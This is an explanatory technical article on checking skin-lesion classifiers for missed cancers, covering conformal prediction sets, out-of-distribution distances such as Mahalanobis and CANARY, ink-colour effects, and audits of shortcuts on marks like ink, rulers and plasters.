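To build sets with a 95% guarantee, a team takes 199 images with confirmed diagnoses that it did not use to train the classifier. For each image, it records the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. It then finds the tenth-lowest of these values, say 0.04. For a new image, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.04. If the classifier gives 0.80 to seborrhoeic keratosis, 0.12 to melanoma, 0.05 to a mole and 0.03 to basal cell carcinoma, the set contains the first three. Because the set includes melanoma, the service refers the patient.

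The guarantee comes from ranking the new image with the other 199 by the probability the classifier gives to each image's true diagnosis. If the new image comes from the same population as the rest, it is equally likely to have any rank. The set leaves out the true diagnosis only if the new image is among the lowest ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%. The argument works for any classifier, however inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a poor classifier produces larger sets, which send more patients to a dermatologist.

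The guarantee is an average over all lesions, which is a serious weakness when cancer is rare. Among 1,000 lesions with 60 cancers, it allows about 50 sets to omit the true diagnosis. If all 50 were for cancers and listed only harmless diagnoses, the service would miss 50 of its 60 cancers and still meet the guarantee.

The solution is to set a separate cut-off for each cancer, using only images of that cancer. For melanoma, the team would take 199 proven melanomas and set the cut-off at the tenth-lowest melanoma score. This is almost how teams ordinarily set a 95% sensitivity threshold, so a device like DERM may already be close to the guarantee for melanoma. But the 95% is also an average over the samples of 199 melanomas that a team might have drawn. With any one sample, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

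The biopsy-proven melanomas must also represent those the service will see. Verification bias makes this doubtful, because melanomas that looked harmless and were never biopsied are missing from the sample. A new camera can suddenly make the sample unrepresentative without any visible change in the prediction sets. If the disease isn't on the classifier's list, no set can contain the true diagnosis, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

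## Measuring how unusual an image looks inside the network

If a classifier gives a melanoma a score of 0.001 against a threshold of 0.05, no check on its scores will flag the error. The image's features, the numbers from which the network calculates those scores, may still differ from those of the training images, and several checks measure this difference as a distance. These checks can detect some unfamiliar diseases, cameras and marks, but they are poor at finding wrong answers on ordinary-looking lesions. In tests on skin images, they also detected some ink colours much better than others, and in one study they rated an unfamiliar type of photograph as more typical than the familiar type.

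### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average for each diagnosis, in units of how much the training images normally vary. Developers run the training images through the network and average the features for each class. They also calculate a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The usual method, as set out in *MahaVar* (2026), shares one covariance matrix across all classes. The squared distance for a new image x is

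D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average of those features for class c, S is the covariance matrix, and min_c means the smallest value across the classes. A team treats the image as unusual if D² is above a threshold that few ordinary images exceed.

Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently. Feature 1 has a standard deviation of 2 and feature 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the formula divides the squared difference in feature 1 by 4 and the squared difference in feature 2 by 0.25. The average mole is at (0, 0) and the average melanoma is at (6, 3).

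| | Features | Ordinary distance from the average mole | Squared Mahalanobis distance from moles | Squared Mahalanobis distance from melanomas | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.25 | 38.25 | 2.25 |
| Image B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Image B is half as far from the average mole as image A in ordinary distance, but its D² is four times as large because training images often differ by 3 along feature 1 and seldom by 1.5 along feature 2.

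The method assumes that every class forms a single oval cloud of the same shape, which is often wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) shows classes whose features clearly do not share a covariance, and gives each class its own. But a covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct values, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred images of a rare disease. A simpler adjustment, Mahalanobis++, divides each image's feature vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). This can bring the features closer to the assumed shape.

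Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance from the new image to the kth closest training image:

d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x_k)‖

If the five closest training images are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 units away, the distance to the kth closest is 0.7 for k = 3 and 1.2 for k = 5. A larger k makes the result depend less on one odd training image. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) used k = 50 for a collection of everyday images with ten classes and k = 200 for one with 100 classes.

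The two distances can rank the same images differently. Suppose the moles in the example form two narrow groups, centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Their average is still (0, 0), although no training image is there. A new image at (0, 0) has a D² of 0, the most typical value possible, but its nearest neighbours are about two units away. An image in the middle of either group has a D² of 1 and many close neighbours.

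### Unusual images and wrong answers

OOD detection means finding images unlike the training data, whereas error detection means finding images the classifier mislabels. A method can be good at one and bad at the other, because the classifier can label an unusual image correctly or a typical image incorrectly.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image like the training data | An ordinary mole labelled benign | A melanoma that looks like a mole, labelled benign |
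| OOD image | A mole with ink beside it, labelled benign | A Merkel cell carcinoma labelled benign |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong, along with 60 of the 950 familiar images. A perfect OOD detector would send the 50 OOD images to a dermatologist, who would correct the 20 errors. The other 60 errors, three-quarters of the total, would remain uncorrected. If the detector ranked the familiar images at random, its AUROC would be 1.0 for finding OOD images but only about 0.61 for finding errors.

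Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a much larger gap in practice. They tested how well 20 scores separated right answers from wrong ones on altered and unusual everyday photographs. On their main network, ViT-B/16, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average AUROC of 0.85. Mahalanobis distance had 0.42 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.49, no better than chance (0.5).

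Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag an OOD image that the classifier labels correctly. Some want classifiers to cope with changes such as ink and OOD detectors to flag only new diseases. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, reply that a mark can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis, so a correct label may be luck. In their tests on skin images, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on images with black ink.

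A clinic can reasonably flag every unusual image or only likely errors, depending on the purpose of the alert. A dermatologist's time is better spent on likely errors than on every inked mole. But a sudden run of inked moles shows the team that someone has stopped following the photography rules, even if the classifier labels them all correctly.

### How CANARY adds distance to confidence

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, uses both MSP and a distance meant to supply information MSP lacks. It works on an existing network without retraining.

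ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 features, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reduces them to one number. For any image, MSP changes fastest along one direction in the space of these features, and a small move in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves MSP almost unchanged. Two images can therefore have the same MSP and quite different features.

A typical skin classifier's probabilities can miss large changes in the network's internal features. With seven diagnoses, the final layer calculates seven raw scores, and softmax uses only the differences between them, six of which are independent. If the network has 768 features and a linear final layer, the features can change by a large amount in at least 762 independent directions without changing any of the probabilities.

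Many of those directions may have nothing to do with errors, so Shin and Kim tested which distances still helped when combined with MSP. Measuring distance within the predicted class, rather than from the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone. When they added MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The distance mostly measured how clearly an image belonged to one class, which MSP already reflects.

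CANARY therefore begins by removing the directions in which the training images vary most, since these tend to be the ones that separate the classes. Principal component analysis finds these directions, called components, from the features of training images that the network classified correctly. CANARY removes the top 512 and keeps what is left, the residual:

r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(f(x) − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the features, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of V are the 512 components. For ViT-B/16, the residual has 256 dimensions. In the two-feature example, the main component is feature 1, so an image that differs from the average by 3 along feature 1 and 1.5 along feature 2 has a residual of (0, 1.5).

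Removing components made little difference. When Shin and Kim varied the number of removed components from zero to 90% of the number of features, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of their five main networks. They argue that MSP already accounts for the extra information, so leaving it in does no harm. Removing it does reduce the amount of stored data.

CANARY then measures nearest-neighbour distance within the predicted class. If the network labels a lesion a mole, CANARY compares the lesion's residual with those of moles that the network classified correctly in training, and takes the distance to the 100th closest. A lesion that resembles the training melanomas but not the training moles should therefore get a large distance if the network labels it a mole.

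MSP and distance have different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles. It uses validation images, which developers keep separate from the training data, and again includes only those the network classified correctly. If 970 of 1,000 such images have a distance no greater than the new image's, the new image's typicality, s_r, is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. If 600 of the 1,000 have an MSP no higher than the new image's, its confidence percentile, s_m, is 0.60. An image with a larger distance than all 1,000 would have a typicality of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, so the software has to set a small minimum for typicality.

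The final score combines the two percentiles:

score = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. The weight w sets how much MSP counts. Shin and Kim chose it by splitting the validation images in half, finding the w that gave the best AUROC on one half, and checking it on the other. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the results. They used no altered or unusual images to choose w.

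The two invented images below show the effect of the weight.

| | Confidence percentile | Typicality | Score at w = 0.80 | Score at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image C | 0.60 | 0.03 | −1.11 | −0.66 |
| Image D | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.87 | −0.91 |

MSP alone would rank C as safer than D. At a weight of 0.80, C's large distance moves it below D. At 0.95, C ranks above D again, although only 3% of correctly classified validation images are further from their class than C is. Shin and Kim's procedure produced a weight of 0.95 for two of the five networks, 0.80 for two and 0.70 for one.

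### What CANARY gained

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Each of the five networks had 77 test conditions, making 385 in all. Of the 77, 75 were sets of digitally damaged photographs, covering 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. The other two were a set of natural photographs that networks find hard and a set of drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

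CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 comparisons when measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the lowest area possible for a classifier of that accuracy. When measured by AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

The gains were also small. These are average AUROCs for finding errors across the 77 conditions.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | CANARY |
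|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.4231 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8070 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.7756 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

On EfficientNet-B4, which gained the most, CANARY ranked a right answer above a wrong one in about nine more of every 1,000 pairs than MSP did. On ViT-B/16, the gain was about one pair per 1,000. The largest gain in any published breakdown was for EfficientNet-B4 on drawings and other renditions, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

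The 382 wins are less impressive than they seem. When MSP has a weight of 0.95, the combined score can hardly be much better or worse than MSP alone. The 385 conditions also aren't independent, because most of them use damaged versions of the same photographs. Still, CANARY never did much worse than MSP, while other methods that combined or replaced MSP sometimes did.

CANARY helped most when MSP was weakest on ordinary validation images. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same design but different final training. CANARY raised AUROC by 0.08 percentage points for the version with the better MSP and by 0.42 for the other. A developer could use this pattern to estimate in advance whether CANARY is worth adding, but the pattern comes from nine networks trained on everyday photographs and may not hold for skin images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday images, a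 method based on the distance to the boundary between classes had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on both networks tested.

Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work. One obstacle is that CANARY needs at least 100 correctly classified training images per class. If a classifier has 120 training images of a rare diagnosis and gets 75% of them right, only 90 are usable. A smaller k would solve this but make the distance noisier. The shortage should matter less for missed cancers, because CANARY compares each image with training images from its predicted class. A melanoma labelled as a mole would be compared with moles, which are plentiful.

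A missed melanoma can also have the same network features as a typical mole. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect such an error, because the image is close to its predicted class and the confidence is high.

### Ink colour and the Invisible Gorilla Effect

Anthony and colleagues at the University of Oxford found that many out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods were better at detecting an unfamiliar mark when its colour resembled the lesion's. This resembles a well-known psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

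Researchers went through the ISIC archive by hand and recorded the colours of ink marks and of colour charts, the reference patches that some photographers place beside a lesion. They trained networks to separate benign from malignant lesions on 25,266 images without ink, charts or rulers, then tested whether 40 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods could tell images with ink or charts from 6,316 ordinary ones. Across the study, which also covered chest X-rays and factory parts, they tried 3,795 settings of these methods.

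They classified a colour as similar or dissimilar by its distance from the average lesion colour, which has red, green and blue values of (176, 116, 77). For charts, they set the limit at 90 units. The average red chart, at (222, 52, 57), is 81 units away and so counts as similar, while the average black chart, at (66, 61, 60), is 124 units away and counts as dissimilar.

These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet18 network. The similar colours were red for ink, and red, orange and yellow for charts.

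| Method | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| MSP | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

The abstract reports that AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The gap in the table is smaller because dissimilar ink also includes purple and green. On average across the ink and chart tests, AUROC was 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours with feature-based methods, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based methods. MSP varied less with colour, but it was close to guessing on the charts, so its AUROC had less room to fall.

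The evidence on red ink is limited because only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 that had black ink alone. The researchers trained 25 versions of the network, which shows how much the results depend on training but doesn't make up for the shortage of images. With 22 images, a measured AUROC of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.65 to 0.89.

Their other experiments are more convincing, though the effects were smaller. When they digitally recoloured the red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.967 to 0.938. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, the AUROC rose from 0.954 to 0.961. Only the colour had changed, so differences between hospitals or patients can't explain these results. On chest X-rays, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones when the network had trained on ordinary images,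 in which the heart is bright, but harder when it had trained on images with the heart darkened.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to directions in which the features vary a lot. Training images differ widely in colour, so a black mark may move an image along a direction in which ordinary images already vary. The Mahalanobis formula divides by that variance. In the two-feature example, a mark that moved an average mole by 3 along feature 1 would put it at a squared distance of only 2.25 from the mole average, but the same move along feature 2 would put it at 36. In one layer of ResNet18, the directions most sensitive to ink colour tended to have higher variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

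Based on this explanation, the researchers removed the five feature components that best separated similar from dissimilar chart colours, then tested the method on ink. For Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for dissimilar ink rose from 0.636 to 0.758, while for red ink it barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.775. Removing ten components lowered both to below 0.6. The researchers compared five with ten on these same ink images, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Removing components also made XOOD-M, another feature-based method, worse on both groups of ink. Randomly varying the colours during training was even less reliable, and the stronger version reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

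Even the original AUROCs are probably better than a hospital would get. For each kind of mark, the researchers reported results from the settings, including the network layer, that worked best on that mark. A hospital can't do this for a mark it hasn't encountered yet. The choice of layer matters because at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. The study also left out foundation models such as PanDerm because their training data might have included the test images.

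### When unfamiliar photographs look typical

A network can also learn features that make an unfamiliar kind of image look more typical than a familiar one. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) tested distance measures on networks trained to diagnose skin lesions from ISIC dermoscopic images. The unfamiliar images were clinical smartphone photographs from the PAD-UFES-20 collection.

The networks had gone through domain-adversarial training, which is meant to make a classifier work equally well on images from different sources. A second part of the network learns to predict which collection an image came from, and the training adjusts the features to make that prediction harder. Tran tested 13 networks at three strengths of an added penalty, which pushed information about the disease and about the image source into separate sets of features. All 13 used 16 features to represent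 the lesion.

| Method for telling clinical photographs from dermoscopic images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.40 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 10 | 0.41 |
| Energy, a confidence score based on the raw scores | 0.45 |
| Probes | 0.72–0.81 |

At every strength of the penalty, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing at telling clinical photographs from dermoscopic images. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of the clinical photographs would also have flagged about 98% of the dermoscopic images. Without the added penalty, the clinical photographs were closer to the training averages (median squared distance 8.57) than the dermoscopic test images were (13.50), even though the network had trained to diagnose dermoscopic images.

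The probes show that the features still contained information about the source. For example, a single feature could have values of −3, −2, 2 and 3 for four dermoscopic images and about 1 for every clinical photograph. The dermoscopic average is 0, so the clinical photographs are closer to it than any of the dermoscopic images are. A probe can learn that values near 1 mean a clinical photograph, but it needs labelled examples from both collections. A distance uses only the training images, so it can't learn this. Reversing the distance would raise its AUROC only from 0.40 to 0.60.

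The most likely reason for the low distances is the training, which rewarded the network for representing clinical and dermoscopic images similarly. But that should push AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. The further drop may be partly because clinical photographs tend to fall near the mole class. Without the added penalty, 62% of them were closest to the average mole, compared with 53% of the dermoscopic images. Tran found that neither this nor differences in the overall size of the features fully accounted for the gap, and left the cause open.

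The adversarial training had used these clinical photographs, without their diagnoses, to try to make them indistinguishable from the other images, so the result doesn't show that distances fail on every new camera. On a ResNet-50 without this training, distances had an average AUROC of 0.83, and two of the three probes had almost 1.0. But that was a single network with a different design and 2,048 features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Tran also tested only whether the methods could identify the source of an image, not whether they could find wrong diagnoses.

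A maker might use adversarial training so that its classifier works with a second type of camera, then rely on feature distances to warn of images from that camera. The training could make the warning useless, and the maker could not tell this from the classifier's accuracy.

### Choosing a check and testing it locally

None of these results justifies replacing confidence with distance to find missed cancers. A service with separate cancer thresholds should start with m, which measures how close a cleared lesion came to being flagged. A maker could replace MSP with m in CANARY's formula and compare each cleared lesion with correctly cleared ones. Shin and Kim did not test that version, so the maker would need to check that it works on lesions with confirmed diagnoses.

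Nearest-neighbour distance is a reasonable first choice for finding new cameras, marks and diseases. On ResNet18, it was six to nine percentage points better than Mahalanobis distance on ink and about five points worse on colour charts. Both take little computation, so a maker can record both. The hospital usually can't calculate either, because the maker holds the network and the training features. Before launch, the hospital should ask whether the software can return a distance with each result.

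The hospital's team can test how well a distance performs on its own images, which a published AUROC can't predict. It first takes 1,000 ordinary images from its own clinic and sets the threshold so that 50 of them exceed it. It then collects about 100 images for each problem it expects, such as an unapproved dermatoscope, ink in several colours, photographs taken from too far away, or diseases missing from the classifier's list. Photographing the same lesions with and without the problem gives the fairest comparison.

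The maker should keep the results for each problem separate, because averaging a success on colour charts with a failure on black ink could hide the failure. If 60 of 100 images exceed the threshold, the true share is probably between 50% and 69%. If only about five do, the distance is no better than chance for that problem. If fewer do, the images may look more typical than ordinary ones, as the clinical photographs did in Tran's study. The maker should choose the network layer and other settings using some of the problems and test them on others, because the next problem will probably be one that nobody included in the tests.

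A test for missed cancers needs far more data than one hospital has. NHS England's white paper includes 40 melanomas that DERM labelled benign, from all the participating hospitals. Suppose a team ranks all the lesions labelled benign by m, and again by m combined with distance, and sends the top 10% of each list for a second read. If the combined ranking found eight melanomas that m alone missed, but missed two that m alone found, this would be weak evidence for adding distance, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

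A new software version can change the features completely. The maker then has to recalculate the distances from its training images, and the hospital has to set a new threshold and repeat its tests.

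## Testing whether the network relies on irrelevant marks

Feature distances can miss a shortcut because an inked lesion looks typical if many training melanomas had ink beside them. A team has to add or remove a mark and check whether the prediction changes to find out whether a classifier relies on ink, rulers, plasters or a colour cast. Methods that examine the network's features can help identify which marks to test, but some of them raise false alarms when a mark and a diagnosis often occur together.

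### Containing a mark and relying on it

A network's features can contain information about ink even if its diagnoses don't depend on ink. Suppose two classifiers share two features, lesion irregularity and ink. Classifier A's melanoma score is 2 × irregularity. Classifier B's is 2 × irregularity + 3 × ink. Both flag any lesion that scores at least 4.

| | Irregularity | Ink | Score from A | Score from B |
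|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Same mole with ink | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Melanoma | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Same melanoma with ink | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A probe trained to detect ink from these features would be right every time for both classifiers. But only B relies on ink, and it flags the harmless mole when someone draws beside it.

A probe can also appear to detect ink when the features don't encode it. Suppose the only feature is irregularity, which all the melanomas and none of the moles have, and 80 of 100 melanomas and 10 of 100 moles in the test images have ink. A probe that predicts ink for every irregular lesion is right for 170 of the 200 images, or 85%. To avoid this, the team needs inked and uninked images with the same mix of diagnoses.

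### Adding and removing the mark

The most direct test is to take images with confirmed diagnoses, add the mark to a copy of each, and run both versions through the classifier. This requires only the classifier's answers, so a hospital can do it without access to the features if the maker accepts test images.

Suppose a classifier flags 190 of 200 melanomas. After the team adds ink marks to all 200 images, the classifier clears 14 that it had flagged and flags two that it had cleared, so sensitivity falls from 95% to 89%. If ink had no consistent effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The team should repeat the test on harmless lesions, because a mark can also cause false alarms.

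Removing a mark is harder, because software has to generate the skin underneath and may alter the lesion. The editing itself can also change the network's output, so as a control the team can paste a patch of ordinary skin of the same size in the same place.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested networks they had deliberately given a shortcut. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images in the 2019 ISIC competition's training set. A ResNet50 trained on these images was 87% accurate on ordinary test images. With the circle on every test image, its accuracy fell to 28%, and the share of other lesions it labelled melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

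In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) used a similar circle but measured the effect of leaving it out. Even a network trained with the circle on 90% of melanomas lost only 7.0 percentage points of balanced accuracy when the test images had no circles. A network can recognise most melanomas without the circle and still call a mole melanoma because of it, so a team that tests only by removing marks could badly underestimate the danger.

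### What heat maps can miss

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's score. Pahde and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score for one diagnosis. It divides that score among the units of each earlier layer, according to their contributions, until every pixel has a share.

The result shows where the contribution came from but not what caused it. If ink crosses a lesion, a bright patch there could come from the ink or the pigment. A colour cast covers the whole picture, so there is no specific location to highlight.

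Checking thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so Pahde and colleagues grouped similar ones and looked for unusual groups. Among melanoma images, they found the black circle this way, which is always in the same place. Rulers can lie anywhere, so images with rulers formed a group only when the researchers compared the contributions of internal features instead of pixels. With the same approach, they also found plasters in images of moles, and reflections and skin-marker ink in images of benign keratoses.

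People still had to inspect each group, because an unusual group may reflect a rare but real sign of disease. A very common shortcut may not form an unusual group.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in the space of features that corresponds to a mark such as ink. To find one, a team runs images with and without ink through the network, records their features at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector, h, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. A simpler way to find the vector is to subtract the average features of the images without ink from the average features of the images with ink.

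The vector gives any new image x an ink score:

s(x) = hᵀa(x)

Here a(x) is the image's list of features at that layer. The team can also test whether the network relies on an irrelevant mark by calculating whether the melanoma score rises as the features move along the vector h.

This test can fail for the same reason as a probe. In the two-feature example, if the inked and uninked images have the same mix of diagnoses, subtracting their averages gives the vector (0, 1). Adding this vector to an image's features leaves A's score unchanged and raises B's by 3, which correctly shows that only B relies on ink. If instead three-quarters of the inked lesions and a quarter of the uninked ones are melanomas, average irregularity is 2.5 with ink and 1.5 without, so the vector becomes (1, 1). Adding it raises A's score by 2, which wrongly suggests that A relies on ink.

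Concept vectors find marked images more dependably than single features do. On a ResNet50, Pahde and colleagues' vector for rulers had an AUROC of almost 1.0. Its average precision, which is high when few images without rulers rank near the top, was 0.92, compared with 0.70 for the best single feature. Annotators had missed the rulers in some of the highest-scoring images labelled as having none.

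### ICON and its tests for false alarms

Rane and colleagues introduced ICON to prevent these false alarms by analysing all the labelled marks and the diagnosis together. It first finds combinations of marks and diagnoses that vary most closely with combinations of features. Within each combination, it starts with the mark or diagnosis that has the largest weight and attributes to each later one only the variation that the earlier ones did not explain. ICON reports the rest of the layer's variation as unexplained.

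Suppose a feature follows the diagnosis exactly, and ink has a correlation of 0.6 with the diagnosis. On its own, ink would explain 0.6², or 36%, of the feature's variation. ICON accounts for the diagnosis first, which explains all of the variation, so it attributes none of it to ink.

The researchers tested ICON on the same ISIC collection with nine artefacts. Seven were real marks, such as rulers and plasters, and the researchers inserted the other two, a circle and a timestamp. They removed 795 of the 25,331 images because these already contained a microscope circle. They then trained ten networks, varying the share of melanomas with the inserted circle from 0% to 90%. The circle's share of the total importance that ICON assigned to the marks and diagnoses rose from about zero to 43% at the output.

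The false-alarm tests checked networks for marks that were absent from their training images, so the correct importance of each mark was zero. The tests varied how often the marks appeared in the test images.

| | Circle, in a network trained without it | Timestamp, in a network trained only with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the test images | 0.30–0.94 with melanoma | 0.32–0.95 with the circle |
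| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Probe | Rose with the correlation, to 12% | Rose with the correlation |
| Concept vectors | High and unstable | About 9% with one method, 0.5–11% with another |

The network trained without circles also shows that a network can contain information about a mark without relying on it. Its early layers contained information about the circle, but little of it remained in the later layers.

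These results make ICON a better screening tool than a probe, but it can underestimate a real shortcut. Suppose a feature equals the diagnosis plus 0.8 times ink, with both on the same scale. If ink and diagnosis are uncorrelated in the test images, ICON attributes 39% of the feature's variation to ink. At a correlation of 0.9, it attributes only 4% to ink, because it assigns all the variation they share to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues tested how well ICON detected the real shortcut only at a correlation of 0.30, so a team should use test images in which marks and diagnoses are weakly correlated.

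Images with real marks were also scarce. In the whole collection, 184 images were labelled as showing plasters and 260 as showing rulers, so the tenth used for testing would have contained only about 18 with plasters and 26 with rulers. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests.

### Sparse autoencoders and the redness experiment

Concept vectors and ICON can only test marks that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder can reveal others. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each image's features by adding together a few components from a large collection:

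f(x) ≈ Σ_i a_i v_i + b

Here v_i is the direction of component i, a_i is how active it is in the image, and b is a constant. Researchers look at the images in which a component is most active and try to name what those images have in common. They then estimate the component's contribution to an answer by multiplying a_i by how fast the answer's score changes with a_i. If a_i is 2 and the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of a_i, the contribution is about 0.6.

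Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined WhyLesion-CLIP, a network trained to match images of skin lesions with text. They trained a simple classifier on its features to separate melanomas from other lesions. Two of the components that contributed most to the classification corresponded to red or pink colour in the background.

To test whether redness mattered, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, capping it at the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%. A team that tracked this average could have overlooked about 206 additional missed cases per 1,000 melanomas.

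The experiment shows that the classifier's answers depend on colour, but not that they depend on the background, because the edit also changed the lesion, where redness can be a real sign of disease. The edit may also have removed detail. The average lesion that Anthony and colleagues measured has a red value of 176 out of 255, so doubling it reaches the maximum. The same probably happens to the surrounding skin, which would remove any contrast in red between the two. Changing only the skin around the lesion would be a better test of reliance on the background.

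### Checking that a correction worked

Dreyer and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly varying the features along the "redness" direction while they retrained the simple classifier. Melanoma accuracy then fell by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6 when they increased the redness.

Pahde and colleagues compared several corrections for their black circle. One retrains the network, adding a penalty when its answers change along the circle's concept vector. Another removes that direction from the features of every image without retraining.

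| Network | Correction | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with the circle on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 87% | 28% |
| ResNet50 | Penalty | 86% | 76% |
| ResNet50 | Direction removed | 82% | 59% |
| VGG16 | None | 85% | 25% |
| VGG16 | Penalty | 82% | 64% |
| VGG16 | Direction removed | 42% | 58% |
| ViT | None | 81% | 27% |
| ViT | Penalty | 81% | 31% |
| ViT | Direction removed | 81% | 30% |

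Removing the direction halved VGG16's accuracy on ordinary images, probably because the direction also carried useful information. Removing it only from images that seemed to contain the circle kept accuracy at 84%.

On the vision transformer (ViT), the penalty cut measured sensitivity to the concept vector from 1.47 to 0.00, but the network still misclassified more than two-thirds of the circled images. On the ResNet50, the penalty greatly improved accuracy on circled images, but the circle's share of the heat map fell only from 55% to 42%, so the heat map could make the correction look less effective than it was. A maker should therefore judge a correction by repeating the edited-image test on both marked and ordinary images.

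### Errors in the labels

All methods that need labelled marks depend on people labelling them correctly. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the labels in SkinCon, a collection of clinical photographs that dermatologists labelled for signs such as redness and scaling. Within the same disease, the odds that an image had a redness label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if annotators recorded redness in 50% of light-skin images of a disease, they would record it in about 15% of dark-skin images.

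A network trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25. Three software methods for finding wrong labels did not solve the problem. They had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65 for finding images where a dermatologist's caption mentioned redness but the label did not, while ranking images by how often images of the same disease were labeled as showing redness gave 0.72. All three methods relied on the network trained on the doubtful labels.

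Li and colleagues could not confirm that annotators had missed redness on dark skin. Some of the difference between skin tones may be real, and the dermatologists who wrote the captions had only the same photographs as the annotators. The study also covered signs of disease, not ink or rulers. But redness is hard to see on dark skin, and faint or dark ink may be too. Before an audit, a second person who doesn't know the diagnosis or the classifier's prediction should relabel a sample of images from each skin tone group.

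### From an audit to a running check

Once an audit has found a mark that affects the network's output, the maker can score every new image for that mark. The maker sets a threshold using images from the hospital, and staff check a sample of images above and below it by eye. Each month, the team compares referral rates for images with and without the mark, then compares error rates as diagnoses arrive.

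A difference in referral rates doesn't prove that the mark caused it. In this invented month, GPs had put ink beside lesions that worried them, so those lesions might have been referred more often even without the ink.

| | With ink: referred | Without ink: referred |
|---|---|---|
| GP very concerned | 56 of 80 (70%) | 126 of 180 (70%) |
| GP less concerned | 4 of 20 (20%) | 144 of 720 (20%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |

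The classifier refers inked lesions twice as often as lesions without ink, but the difference disappears among lesions that caused the same level of concern. A team should make similar comparisons within each clinic and type of camera.

If missed cancers start to cluster, the team can compare them with cancers that the classifier caught in the same period. Suppose six of 12 missed cancers have a plaster in the picture, compared with ten of 100 caught ones. By chance alone, at least six of the missed cancers would have a plaster about 0.2% of the time, though checking more marks makes such an accidental pattern more likely. The next step is to remove the plasters from the pictures of missed cancers, add them to the pictures of caught ones, and see which of the classifier's answers change.

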